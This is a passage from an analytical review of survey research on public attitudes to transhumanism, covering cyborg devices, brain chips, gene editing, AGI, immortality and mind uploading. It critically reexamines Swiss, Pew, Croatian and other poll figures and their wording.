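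Latzer and colleagues also give 2023 figures for two of the statements, from an online survey of 1,008 people. Agreement that converging technologies can develop human abilities fell from 27% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, and agreement that they can solve nearly all social problems fell from 13% to 8%. Both drops are larger than chance would normally produce.

The declines also offer some evidence about why regular AI users are keener. If using ChatGPT had made people believe in the technical improvement of humanity, belief would probably have risen over those two years, because many people took up such tools. It seems more likely that people who were already enthusiastic about technology were quicker to try AI. But something else could have lowered belief in the meantime, and two surveys aren't enough to tell.

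### Headbands and microchips

To make the subject more concrete, the survey also asked about "cyborg technologies", products that people wear or implant to go beyond their biological limits. The examples included headbands that measure brain activity and try to improve concentration or sleep, and microchips under the skin that track body temperature or open doors. The definition excluded medically necessary devices such as pacemakers.

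In the survey, 31% said they knew of such products. Awareness was higher among men (36%) than women (27%), and much higher among people under 30 (43–44%) than those over 70 (16%). About a quarter of those who knew of the products, or 8% of the sample, also claimed to use them. But when the researchers asked these users which products they had, some named fitness watches, smart jewellery and blood pressure monitors, which don't fit the definition, and nobody named an implant. Latzer and colleagues accept that 8% is too high. The 31% may well be too high too, since a person who mistakes a fitness watch for a cyborg technology will also claim to know about cyborg technologies.

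In 2023 the team had asked about wearable products and implants separately, and 37% knew of the wearables and 35% of the implants. A question covering both should get at least as many yes answers as a question about either one, so the 31% means that awareness fell or that people responded differently to the new wording. Americans seem no better informed about the more ambitious devices, judging by YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), in which 61% had heard nothing about brain–machine interfaces.

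According to Latzer and colleagues, 10% of Swiss internet users intend to use cyborg technologies once they are available and affordable, 77% don't, and 14% are undecided. But the note under their chart limits these figures to people who know of the products and don't yet use them, about 23% of the sample, or roughly 250 people. If the note is correct, the 10% is about 25 people, a little over 2% of everyone surveyed. The researchers also write that intention declines with age, from 22% among teenagers to 13% among the over-70s. The overall figure can be 10% only if some of the groups in between scored lower than the over-70s, and each age group must have been tiny.

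These respondents can be roughly compared with those of 2023. The share intending to use such products was about the same then, at 13%, but firm refusals have since risen from 64% to 77%, while the undecided share has fallen from 24% to 14%.

The hopes that people attached to these products were modest and mostly practical. A quarter thought they could make daily life much more convenient, and 15% that they could markedly improve thinking and concentration. Only 13% thought they could lengthen life considerably, down from 20% in 2023, and 11% that they could help humanity reach a higher form of life. Far more people agreed with the dangers on the list:

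- new kinds of cybercrime (78%)
- new invasions of privacy (67%)
- growing pressure on everyone to use the products (65%)
- new inequalities (64%)
- people losing control of the technology (45%)

That last fear was down from 52% in 2023, and worries about malfunctions and damage to health had fallen too. Some hopes weakened along with some fears, so the extra refusals probably don't come from growing alarm. The idea may just have lost some of its novelty.

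### Expecting AGI and welcoming it

The survey's AGI statement was that there will be general-purpose AI applications that are superior to people in most or nearly all areas of life at the same time. This is a demanding version of AGI because machines must surpass people, not just match them. Even so, 45% agreed, 28% disagreed and 27% didn't know.

Of those who agreed, 59% expected AGI within five years and another 25% within six to ten. About 27% of the whole sample (0.45 × 0.59) therefore expected AGI by 2030, more than agreed with any of the four statements about improving people. Regular AI users were more likely than other respondents to expect AGI, but those who did were slightly less likely to expect it within five years (56%, compared with 63% of the other respondents who expected it).

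When the researchers then asked what effects such AI would have on humanity if it came to exist, 60% said negative, 17% positive and 24% neutral. The three answers account for everyone, including people who had just said they didn't know whether AGI would ever exist, so some of the "neutral" answers probably come from people with no opinion. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 34% of Americans expected high-level machine intelligence to be bad for humanity, or about 42% excluding those who didn't know. The Swiss figure is much higher, but the country, year and definition differ, and "negative" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

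Latzer and colleagues also count expecting AGI as a sign of transhumanist belief, and they call it the most widespread transhumanist vision in Switzerland. This classification is doubtful, because a person who expects AGI may dread it.

They don't publish the two answers in combination, but the totals alone set a limit on how many believers can be optimists. Suppose that every one of the 17% who expected good effects also expected AGI to arrive. That would still leave 28% of the sample (45 minus 17) who expected AGI without thinking that it would do good. So at least 62% of the believers (28 out of 45) were not optimists. The same subtraction works for each group:

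| Group | Expect AGI | Effects positive | Effects negative | Believers who don't expect good effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45% | 17% | 60% | at least 62% |
| Regular AI users | 55% | 24% | 49% | at least 56% |
| Everyone else | 38% | 9% | 71% | at least 76% |
| Men | 52% | 21% | 55% | at least 60% |
| Women | 38% | 11% | 66% | at least 71% |

The figures in the last column are minimums. The real ones are almost certainly higher, because some optimists must have doubted that AGI would come. Some of these believers expected neutral effects rather than bad ones, but most people who expected AGI didn't look forward to it, even among regular AI users.

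The researchers had some reason for their choice. They point out that transhumanist visions of AGI range from enormous gains in welfare to existential risks from losing control of a superior technology. On that view, someone who fears AGI has still adopted an idea of the future that came from transhumanists. In the 1990s, expecting AGI would have been a decent test of transhumanist belief, since hardly anyone outside transhumanist circles expected it. By 2025, the heads of several AI companies were publicly predicting AGI, so people could have picked up the idea from the news. Men and regular AI users were more likely both to expect AGI and to welcome it, so the two attitudes may be loosely connected.

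Age differences are some reason to treat belief in AGI separately from transhumanist beliefs. Agreement that converging technologies can develop human abilities was nearly three times as high among teenagers as among the over-70s. Belief in AGI fell much less with age, from 48% of teenagers and 54% of people in their twenties to 35% of the over-70s. Opinions about AGI's effects hardly varied with age. A factor analysis could test whether the AGI statement belongs with the other four, but Latzer and colleagues don't report one.

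Their choice fits Latzer's theory that transhumanist influence is turning digital technology into a kind of religion. The researchers also looked for signs of this in daily life. For example, 23% agreed that the suggestions in their favourite apps sometimes seem to come from a higher, inexplicable authority, down from 30% in 2023. The researchers class this as mythological thinking, but it might equally be a fair description of a recommendation algorithm by somebody who has no idea how it works. As with AGI, they interpret an answer as a sign of faith when a sceptic could easily give the same answer.

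### Whether people have heard of transhumanism

The Swiss survey measured agreement with transhumanist ideas, not recognition of the word "transhumanism". No one seems to have published a representative poll asking the public whether they know the word.

Spain's public polling institute, the CIS, regularly asks about science and technology, but its 2023 survey, *Percepción de la ciencia y la tecnología*, didn't ask about transhumanism. Interviewers telephoned 2,924 adults that May and asked how interested they were in robotics, genetic engineering and biotechnology, among other fields. When asked how strongly they associated technology with dehumanisation, a quarter gave the highest score, while two thirds did so for progress. In France, Pernaud-Dauverchain (2018), in *Pénétrance des concepts transhumanistes et espérance de vie en état de santé*, studied how far transhumanist concepts had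 reached doctors, who aren't typical of the public.

The belief that few people know the word therefore rests on indirect evidence. The movement is small, and most Swiss internet users didn't know of products that would put its ideas into practice. Another hint comes from CIS's *Encuesta sobre tendencias sociales (V)* (2025), in which 4,031 Spaniards named, in their own words, what the world's two main problems would be in ten years. Wars came first, with 24%. Technology, including dependence on it and its misuse, got 9%, and dehumanisation, probably the closest answer to a worry about transhumanism, got 0.9%. This suggests that very few people have the subject on their minds, but people can know the word without considering transhumanism one of the world's main problems.

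It would be easy to ask people directly whether they have heard of transhumanism, though some would say yes out of politeness or because they could guess the word's meaning from its parts. Including an invented movement in the same list, similar to Bishop's made-up Public Affairs Act, would help correct for this. If 30% of people claimed to have heard of transhumanism and 20% claimed to have heard of the invented movement, real recognition would probably be closer to 10% than to 30%.

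## Pew's surveys on enhancing the human body and brain

People who don't know the word "transhumanism" can still say whether they would want a chip in their brain. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked about such technologies in 2016 and November 2021, describing each one in a few sentences without mentioning transhumanism. *Human Enhancement*, an essay Pew published with the first survey, says that many supporters of these technologies call themselves transhumanists.

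### What Americans thought in 2016

Pew surveyed 4,726 adults from a probability sample in March 2016, most of them online and about a tenth by post. The margin of error was 2.2 points, according to Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016). Everyone read three descriptions, in random order. Pew Research Center's *Survey questionnaire and topline* (2016) gives them in full:

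- **Gene editing:** changing an embryo's DNA so that the baby has a much lower risk of serious disease throughout life. The text added that these changes could pass to later generations and, over the long term, alter the genetic make-up of the population.
- **Brain chips:** a small surgical implant that gives people a much better ability to concentrate and process information.
- **Synthetic blood:** a transfusion that carries more oxygen and gives people much greater speed, strength and stamina.

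Pew told respondents that researchers were developing the chip and the blood for people with an illness or disability, but that "HEALTHY" people (in capitals) might also use them in future.

| | Gene editing | Brain chip | Synthetic blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a little about it | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Very or somewhat worried | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Very or somewhat enthusiastic | 49% | 34% | 37% |
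| Would want it (gene editing: for their baby) | 48% | 32% | 35% |
| Would not want it | 50% | 66% | 63% |
| Not sure whether it is morally acceptable | 40% | 38% | 41% |

Pew asked about worry and enthusiasm separately, so people could report both. The two figures for gene editing add up to 117%, which means at least 17% of adults were both worried and enthusiastic.

Many of these answers must have been first reactions, since 77% of people had never heard of using synthetic blood in this way. Only 2% didn't say whether they would want it, but that question had no "not sure" option. The question about morality did, and about four in ten people chose it for each technology. Some of the people who said they "probably" would or wouldn't want a transfusion may also have been unsure.

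In the same survey, 54% of respondents thought computer chips would be routinely embedded in people's bodies by 2066. Far fewer wanted a brain chip themselves. Many Swiss people similarly expected general AI but did not welcome it.

### The reasons people gave

Pew asked people whether each of several possible consequences was likely. For each technology, 73% or 74% thought that people would use it before anyone fully understood its health effects. Between 70% and 73% agreed that inequality would increase because only the wealthy could have the technology. That statement combines two claims, so someone who expected prices to fall quickly would have had trouble answering.

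An open question gave a different picture. After people had judged whether a technology was morally acceptable, Pew asked them to explain their answer for the first of the three they had read about. These were the main reasons among those who called it unacceptable:

| Reason | Gene editing | Brain chip | Synthetic blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bible, or changing God's plan | 34% | 21% | 20% |
| Disrupting nature, or crossing a line | 26% | 19% | 25% |
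| Someone could control it or misuse it | 9% | 17% | 10% |
| Healthy people don't need it | 5% | 13% | 17% |
| Unfair advantage, or wider gaps between people | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Side effects | 8% | 6% | 9% |

Few people mentioned inequality, although Pew had just raised it in the questionnaire. It seems that most people will agree inequality is a likely consequence, but few objectors think of it as their reason. Pew had also primed people to mention nature by asking whether each idea was "meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross" or no different from other ways in which humans try to better themselves. Opinion split almost evenly, with 46% choosing "meddling" for gene editing, 49% for synthetic blood and 51% for brain chips. None of these questions mentioned God, so respondents raised the religious objections themselves, and some compared brain chips to the "mark of the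 beast" in the Book of Revelation.

Religion also divided people more sharply than anything else Pew measured. Pew counted people as highly committed if they prayed daily, attended services at least weekly and called religion very important in their lives. Pew Research Center's *Understanding patterns in Americans’ reactions to gene editing, brain chip implants* (2016) reports that 34% of this group wanted gene editing for their baby, compared with 63% of people with low commitment. For brain chips, the figures were 24% and 44%. Between 60% and 65% of the highly committed called each technology meddling with nature, according to Scientific American's *Americans are wary about body enhancement technologies*. On gene editing, the gap between high and low commitment was still about 32 points after Pew controlled for age, sex, race, education and religious affiliation.

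Religion can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the least religious people didn't want a brain chip either. Women were also warier than men, even after Pew controlled for women being more religious on average. For example, 54% of men but 38% of women thought a brain chip was no different from other self-improvement. Race, education, income and age made little difference.

People also cared about how large the improvement would be. 47% said a chip that kept people at their own best level of concentration would be an appropriate use of technology. Support fell to 39% if the chip took them well beyond their own best, and to 30% if it took them far above any known human. This is awkward for transhumanists, whose distinctive proposals are for the largest improvements.

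Pew also held six focus groups, which discussed longer versions of the same descriptions, and told the moderators to keep the discussion to healthy people. Participants broadly agreed that nobody should be forced to accept an enhancement, and many feared a slippery slope towards "superhumans" or human "robots". Some raised practical worries that the survey had not listed, such as criminals enhancing themselves or an implant becoming obsolete without an upgrade. Participants made religious arguments on both sides. Some thought that these technologies amounted to playing God, while others argued that God meant people to make the most of their abilities. This second view can be easy to miss in the survey's categories, because few people who approved of a technology gave it as their reason (5% for gene editing, and fewer for the others).

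### What changed by 2021, and what only seems to have changed

*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports Pew's second survey, which again used a probability sample, this time of 10,260 adults. Half of them (5,107) answered detailed questions about enhancement and the rest about uses of AI. Pew asked again about gene editing and brain chips but replaced synthetic blood with robotic exoskeletons, which it described as wearable devices with built-in AI that would help manual workers lift heavy loads.

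| | Gene editing | Brain chip | Exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a little about it | 55% | 37% | 43% |
| Would want it (gene editing: for their baby) | 48% | 20% | 45% |
| Good idea for society | 30% | 13% | 33% |
| Bad idea for society | 30% | 56% | 24% |
| Meddling with nature | 52% | 63% | 36% |

Between 2016 and 2021, the share of Americans who wanted a brain chip fell from 32% to 20%, and the share who saw it as meddling with nature rose from 51% to 63%. Both changes are far too large to be chance, but Pew had also changed its description of the chip. In 2021 it no longer told people that the implants were being developed for ill or disabled people, and it described a larger improvement, in which people with the chip would process information "far more quickly and accurately". Larger improvements had put people off in 2016, so the new wording could have lowered support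 even if nobody had changed their mind. Pew also changed the question about nature, asking people to imagine that use had become widespread.

Two general questions had the same wording in 2016 and 2021. The share of Americans who thought science had been mostly good for society went from 67% to 65%, and the share who thought so of technology went from 52% to 48%. So their views of science and technology as a whole became only slightly less favorable. Some of the fall in support for brain chips may still be real, but the surveys can't show how much.

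Support for gene editing was 48% in both 2016 and 2021, but this doesn't prove that opinion was stable, because Pew changed the text. The 2016 text warned that gene editing might change the whole population's genes, and when Pew asked about that separately, 49% said it would make gene editing less acceptable. The 2021 text left the warning out, which should have raised support, so support might have fallen slightly if the text had stayed the same.

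The figures for awareness are probably the safest to compare, and they hardly moved. Others shouldn't be compared at all:

- Pew did not repeat its questions on worry and enthusiasm about each technology. It asked whether each was a good or bad idea for society.
- The share expecting brain chips to increase inequality was 73% in 2016 and 57% in 2021, but the newer question said nothing about the wealthy and let people answer that chips would make little difference.
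- An exoskeleton is worn outside the body and comes off at the end of a shift, so its popularity says nothing about whether people had warmed to synthetic blood.

Comparing the surveys can mislead even when a question hardly changed. The share who said that being able to turn a brain chip's effects on and off would make it more acceptable rose from 32% in 2016 to 59% in 2021. It is hard to believe that an off switch became so much more attractive in under six years, and the new description or the neighbouring questions probably explain part of the increase.

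### The same chip for a patient and for a healthy person

Pew admits that the line between treatment and enhancement is blurry (some ethicists count vaccines as enhancements), but the purpose of a technology made an enormous difference to the answers in 2021:

| Technology | Use | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain chip | Help paralysed people move | 77% | 8% |
| Brain chip | Treat age-related mental decline | 64% | 13% |
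| Brain chip | Turn thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Brain chip | Search the internet by thought | 25% | 42% |
| Gene editing | Treat a disease the person has now | 71% | 10% |
| Gene editing | Make a baby more attractive | 5% | 74% |
| Exoskeleton | Help people with physical limitations | 79% | 6% |
| Exoskeleton | Help firefighters lift in emergencies | 77% | 7% |
| Exoskeleton | Extra strength for recreation | 20% | 49% |

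A pollster could therefore truthfully report either that 77% of Americans support brain implants or that 20% want one. Many participants in the focus groups had made a similar distinction, wanting to do everything possible for the sick but to be cautious about improving the healthy.

People supported exoskeletons for firefighters about as strongly as help for disabled people, even though a healthy firefighter wearing one is enhanced by almost any definition. The line between treatment and enhancement doesn't explain this. People seem to care whether somebody needs the technology, and treatment is just the most obvious kind of need. Support is probably also higher because the firefighter can take the exoskeleton off. Turning thoughts into text may have divided people because the question didn't specify who would use it. The technology could treat someone who can't speak or save an office worker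 some typing.

The method matters to people as well as the purpose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* reports that Pew asked the full sample about six goals without naming any technique. Two-thirds were excited about preventing serious diseases in some people, and 11% were concerned. Fewer, 47%, were excited about letting some people "far more quickly and accurately process information", and 23% were concerned. The brain chip question used almost the same words, but only 13% called widespread use of the chips a good idea. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because being excited about a goal is a weaker commitment than endorsing its widespread use. Still, many people seem to like the idea of a faster mind but dislike having a surgeon put a chip in their head. Just over half (53%) said the chips would be more acceptable if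 they needed no surgery.

Answers to Pew's questions about procedures that already exist suggest that people can disapprove of an enhancement without wanting to rule it out. In a separate survey in spring 2016, 61% thought people were too quick to have cosmetic procedures, but 62% called elective cosmetic surgery an appropriate use of technology. 89% said the same of laser eye surgery, which corrects a defect.

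### Croatia and the United States since ChatGPT

Brstilo Lovrić, Singbo and Zujić (2026), in *Attitudes of Croatian Citizens Toward AI-Based Body Augmentation*, asked 500 Croatians whether they would augment their own bodies with AI. Their paper doesn't explain how they found these people or when they questioned them, so the sample may not represent the country. Respondents rated five statements, and the researchers combined the answers into three groups:

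| Purpose | Agree | Undecided | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve health and prevent disease | 14.5% | 22.1% | 63.4% |
| Greater strength and endurance | 11.3% | 20.4% | 68.3% |
| Freezing the body, hoping that AI will allow revival | 10.4% | 14.5% | 75.2% |
| Opening doors, paying and proving identity | 9.3% | 17.7% | 73.1% |
| Controlling devices by thought | 8.9% | 19.8% | 71.3% |

The health statement drew the most support here too, but far less than Pew had found for medical uses. It was about preventing disease in the respondent's own body, whereas Pew's most popular uses helped people who were already ill or disabled. Every statement also mentioned AI, so the results do not show whether people were rejecting the change to their bodies, the AI or both.

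Brstilo Lovrić and colleagues emphasise age. Of the respondents under 35, 22% would accept augmentation for their health, compared with 10% of older people. But that 22% is only 12 of 54 people. The age comparisons also cover only about 282 of the 500 respondents, and the paper doesn't explain why the others are missing. Those others clearly weren't typical, since nearly 13% of the people included were willing to control devices by thought, and the figure for the rest must have been about 4%.

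Younger people were also more often undecided about thought control and physical strength. The researchers interpret this as active reflection on what counts as human, but some may instead have picked the middle of the scale because they had never thought about the question.

Elon University in North Carolina asked how AI might change people without implants. *Methodology and topline findings*, from its Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers a July 2025 poll of 1,005 American adults from a probability panel. The question was how people's interactions with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would change "the essence of being human" by 2035. Of those surveyed, 9% expected change mostly for the better, 25% mostly for the worse, 41% an equal mixture and 5% little or no change. The other 20% didn't know.

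The poll then asked about twelve human traits, and for each one more people expected AI to harm it than to improve it. Respondents were most optimistic about curiosity and the capacity to learn, where 24% expected mostly positive change and 38% mostly negative. They were least optimistic about social and emotional intelligence, at 9% and 55%. For the willingness to think deeply about complex concepts, the figures were 14% and 53%. The public therefore tends to expect AI to weaken human thinking, while some people hope technology will make humans cleverer.

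The survey's wording may have influenced these answers. The question on traits referred to a "coming Humanity-Plus-AI future" and to the "human operating system", phrases that could make any change sound large and a little sinister. It also presented that future as certain.

### Whether wariness of enhancement is like wariness of AI

Pew's second survey is the best one for comparing attitudes to enhancement and AI, because Pew also asked everyone in it how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Of all adults, 37% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% were equally concerned and excited. When Pew asked the concerned group for their main reason, 19% mentioned job losses, 16% surveillance, hacking or privacy, 12% a loss of human connection or human qualities, 8% AI becoming too powerful, and 8% people misusing it.

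Objections based on God and nature were the most common ones to enhancement in 2016, but they don't appear among the published categories for AI. Part of this difference must come from the questions, because Pew asked why an enhancement was morally unacceptable but asked about AI only in terms of concern. The difference is probably too large for the wording alone to explain, though, and people can worry about losing a job to AI without thinking that it violates God's will or nature.

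Other worries overlap, above all those about control. Three-quarters of adults were concerned about AI that would make important life decisions for people, and just as many were concerned about AI that would know people's thoughts and behaviour. When asked about brain chips, 91% expected hackers to access people's information at least some of the time. Most people also wanted stricter testing than existing standards require, both for brain chips (83%) and for driverless cars (87%).

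The groups that hold these attitudes match only partly:

| Group | More concerned than excited about AI | Brain chips are a bad idea for society |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 34% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 61% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 54% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 54% |
| High school or less | 41% | 57% |
| Postgraduate degree | 29% | 54% |
| High religious commitment | not published | 68% |
| Low religious commitment | not published | 44% |

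Women were warier than men of both AI and brain chips. Concern about AI rose with age and fell with education, but opinions on whether brain chips were good for society hardly varied with either. Young adults were more likely than people over 65 to want a chip themselves (29% against 17%), but this difference almost disappeared once Rainie and colleagues controlled for religion, education and sex. In the Swiss survey, by contrast, young people were keener on enhancement but no more hopeful about general AI. The two attitudes did not vary with age in the same way in either country, which would be odd if both came from a general dislike of new technology.

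The report doesn't break down concern about AI by religious commitment, which would be the most useful test because religion matters so much to views on enhancement. It also doesn't show whether the people who disliked brain chips also worried about AI. Pew could work that out, because 5,107 people answered both questions.

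## Surveys that offered people immortality, mind uploading and abundance

Pew asked about devices that a company could plausibly sell within a few decades. Many transhumanists hope for much more, such as an end to ageing, minds that run on computers, or so much wealth that nobody has to work. In *My hobby*, the AI researcher Leo Gao (2026) asked Americans about several of these hopes to learn how far the views of his circle around San Francisco had drifted from everyone else's.

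He first surveyed AI researchers. In late 2024 he asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, what "AGI" stands for, and only 63% knew. He then paid a polling company to survey the general public. The company used an opt-in panel and weighted the answers to match the census.

### Immortality, robots and magic

In early 2025 Gao asked people whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth" if they could. He told them to assume that they could change their mind at any time "if you ever got bored of it". (He had wanted to say that they could die at any time, but the pollster objected.) He knew that many of his friends expected a resounding no, and he expected one himself, but 66% said yes. He went on to ask about other proposals:

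| Proposal | In favour | Against | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health and youth | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Everyone works as they please and lives well, and robots do the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Better thinking abilities for everyone | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much, after inflation | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Everyone lives well on goods that appear by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
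| Colonising space | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Making much longer healthy life a top priority for humanity | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Cryonics, with revival a few decades after death | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Cheap, safe and painless changes to anyone's appearance | 23% | 37% | 40% |

Immortality was the most popular proposal by far. Cryonics met the most opposition, even though the question included a promise of eternal life after revival.

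Gao also let people explain their answers. Some wanted to watch their grandchildren grow up, visit every country or never mourn a relative again, and one looked forward to playing with a dog called Jersey. People's worries included overpopulation, boredom, defying God, and rich people keeping the treatment for themselves. Overpopulation and inequality seemed to be the main worries, so he ran another version in which people had to assume both were solved. The answers hardly changed. He guesses that people object because of a general feeling about immortality rather than any specific problem.

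His test is too weak to support that guess. The new wording could raise support only among the 34% of people who had refused or been unsure, and many of those who worried about overpopulation may already have said yes. Removing the objections to an unpopular proposal, such as cryonics, would have been a better test.

The answers about abundance surprised him most. He had expected at least 80% to want a world in which everyone could work on whatever they liked and still live well, but only 51% did. He wondered whether the robots in the question had reminded people of lost jobs, so he wrote a version in which the goods came from magic and nobody had to give anything up. Support fell to 38%. In a third version he dropped the magic and the freedom from work, and asked only about everyone earning ten times as much. Support barely changed, at 39%, but opposition fell from 34% to 19%. He admits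 that he doesn't know what to conclude. Each rewrite changed several things at once, so it would be hard to tell which change mattered.

### Superintelligence in the same polls

Gao suspected that hardly anyone outside the conference would know the term AGI, so he described superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible. In mid-2025, 25% thought so, and about half a year later 35% did. Both shares are below the 45% of Swiss internet users who expected general AI in summer 2025, although the two surveys described the AI differently.

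Only 6% of respondents thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. That 6% is no higher than the share of bogus answers Pew found among opt-in respondents. When Gao asked about AI that repeatedly improves itself, 12% approved and 69% disapproved. I. J. Good's argument for superintelligence depends on self-improvement, so people who knew it would probably have answered both questions the same way. Some respondents may have pictured self-improving AI as something closer to a software update.

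More people opposed building superintelligence (75%) than thought it was possible (35%). If the samples were similar, at least 40% of people opposed building something that they thought was impossible or weren't sure was possible.

He also gave people a list of risks from AI and asked which ones worried them:

- misinformation and deepfakes (70%)
- fraud and cybercrime (66%)
- privacy and surveillance (59%)
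- losing control of AI (57%)
- job losses and lower wages (56%)

Military use, harm to mental health, bias, inequality and environmental damage each worried between 35% and 38% of respondents. He was surprised that people feared losing control of AI about as much as losing jobs. But respondents were choosing from a list, and when Pew asked concerned Americans for their main reason, more than twice as many mentioned jobs as mentioned AI becoming too powerful.

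Existential risk had not yet become a partisan issue. Two-thirds of people associated preventing it with neither party, and the rest were equally likely to associate it with Democrats or Republicans.

All these figures come with a serious limitation, which is that Gao doesn't report how many people answered. He doesn't name the pollster either, because its terms forbid it, and he says that readers will have to take his word for the numbers. It is possible to work out how large the samples would need to be. For a rise from 25% to 35% to be more than chance would normally produce, each poll needs about 160 people, or about 270 if the weighting cost as much precision as it did in the Annenberg survey. Commercial polls usually have more than that, so the rise is probably real. Smaller differences, such as the one between 37% and 39%, mean very little. (He also gives exactly the same figures for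 colonising space and for making other planets habitable, so one pair may be a copying mistake.)

### Why people might turn down something good

People may be rejecting the hypothetical itself. Someone who hears that everyone could be rich at no cost to anybody may suspect a catch. That would explain why magic did worse than robots, but not why immortality, which is at least as far-fetched, did so well. Disbelief also didn't stop people from having a view on superintelligence.

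A pollster could check for this with a question whose answer is obvious to anyone who accepts the premise. For example, the pollster could ask people to imagine a world in which exercise damages health, and then ask whether doctors there should recommend it. Those who say yes are still answering about the real world, and the pollster could look at their other answers separately.

Another explanation is that Gao offered immortality to the person answering, but asked about most of the other changes as changes for everyone. Someone might want to be cleverer without wanting their rivals to be cleverer too. This would also explain why solving overpopulation made no difference, since one more immortal person would barely add to the population. When he asked about longer life for humanity, only 35% were in favour, though "top priority" sets a high bar. Cryonics fits this explanation less well, because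 it was also a personal offer and far more people refused it than accepted.

People may also accept the premise but dislike its consequences. Some might expect boredom or moral decay if nobody had to work, and one of Gao's readers suggested that a Protestant work ethic explained the opposition. If everyone earned ten times as much, people might expect prices to rise tenfold, regardless of the question's wording on inflation, which could be why so many were undecided.

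Disapproval of vanity seems to explain opposition to changes of appearance better than fear of impersonation does, though the evidence is limited. Gao ran one version that said people could make themselves look like a celebrity and another that mentioned only things like height and facial features. The first should have brought impersonation to mind much more strongly, but the results differed by no more than a percentage point. Disapproval of vanity would also fit Pew's finding that only 5% of Americans favoured editing a baby's genes to make it more attractive.

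Each of the three explanations may be true of some people. The most useful next step would be to run a survey experiment, offering half the sample something for themselves and asking the other half whether the world would be better if everyone had it.

### How many people want to live much longer

In 2013, Pew asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. It asked both whether they would want the treatments themselves and how the treatments would affect society, though not as an experiment. Even when asked about themselves, 56% said they would not want the treatments, according to Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*. HuffPost's *Radical Life Extension, Anti-Aging Prospects Draw Wary Response* reports that a slightly smaller share, 51%, thought the treatments would be bad for society.

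Yet 68% thought most other people would choose to live to 120. Either Americans misjudge one another, or some of them would be more willing to make that choice than they said.

Pew's result is hard to reconcile with the 66% who told Gao that they would live forever. Gao offered far more years than Pew, but also promised youth, perfect health and the option to die. Pew promised none of these, so its respondents might well have imagined spending forty extra years in a nursing home.

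Other surveys suggest that the prospect of good health strongly affects how people feel about longer lives. In a poll by the marketing agency FINN Partners, 61% of Americans said they would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could, and 64% would accept a shorter life if it were free of physical and mental decline, according to National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*. YouGov asked about 1,200 people how long they wanted to live, without promising good health, and only 19% chose "I want to live forever". Another 42% wanted to live longer than normal but not forever, and 23% wanted no more than a normal lifespan. The YouGov figures come from *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on a site that campaigns for life extension.

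A University of Texas study fits this pattern less neatly. Researchers asked more than 900 American adults whether they would take a pill that made them immortal, and only 33% said yes, half the share in Gao's poll. The pill would freeze people at a certain age, and their answers depended on that age, according to The Independent's *Only a third of Americans want to live forever*. Men were keener than women. Perhaps people found a pill harder to accept than an "option" they could give up when they got bored. The samples also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

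In September 2025, Pew Research Center asked 8,750 adults to name the age they would want to live until "if you had a choice". The average answer was 91, about 13 years more than American life expectancy, according to *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*. Three-quarters wanted to reach at least 80, and 29% wanted to reach 100. When the question doesn't mention new medicine, most people seem to imagine an ordinary life that lasts somewhat longer.

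People who approve of much longer lives are also more likely to expect them. In 2013, Pew Research Center found that 38% of those who thought much longer lives would be good for society expected the average American to live to 120 by 2050, compared with 16% of those who thought they would be bad. People may doubt that such long lives are possible because they dislike the idea, or dislike it because it seems unrealistic.

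David Masci, a Pew researcher, told HuffPost that the poll was hard to write because its subject was hypothetical. Pollsters have to make sure people understand the idea, he said, but "you don't want to explain too much because you may start directing their answer".

### Judging a scientist who uploads himself

Mind uploading needs even more explanation than longer life, and psychologists at the University of Helsinki used a story to explain it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave the story to 952 people in four studies. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a public library near Helsinki, and 303 Finnish students.

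In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy each cell's workings to a computer. When the machines finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged his action by rating about ten statements, such as that it was immoral or that the law should forbid it.

Two of the four studies were experiments with different versions of the story. In the library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, depending on the version. Laakasuo and colleagues had thought people might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because those bodies look more familiar, but the destination made no significant difference. Only about 40 people read each version, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

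In the other experiment, the researchers had the scientist swallow a capsule instead of using a needle, in case the injection had disgusted people. They varied whether his heart stopped along with his brain, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Neither made a significant difference.

Everything else in these studies is a correlation between people's traits and their judgements. Three traits predicted the judgements fairly consistently:

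- **Purity**, the importance people attach to ideas such as chastity and decency when they judge right and wrong. People who cared more about purity disapproved more.
- **Sexual disgust**, or how disgusted people would be by things like hearing two strangers have sex. Those who were more easily disgusted disapproved more.
- **Interest in science fiction**, which went with approval.

The researchers measured all three traits together among the students. Each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with 0.14 points less approval. An extra point of sexual disgust went with 0.17 points less, and an extra point on the science-fiction scale with 0.21 points more. A student at the top of the science-fiction scale would therefore approve about 1.3 points more than one at the bottom, if they were alike on the other two traits. But the three traits together explained only 9% of the variation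 in approval among students. The highest share explained was about a third, at the library, using a larger set of traits.

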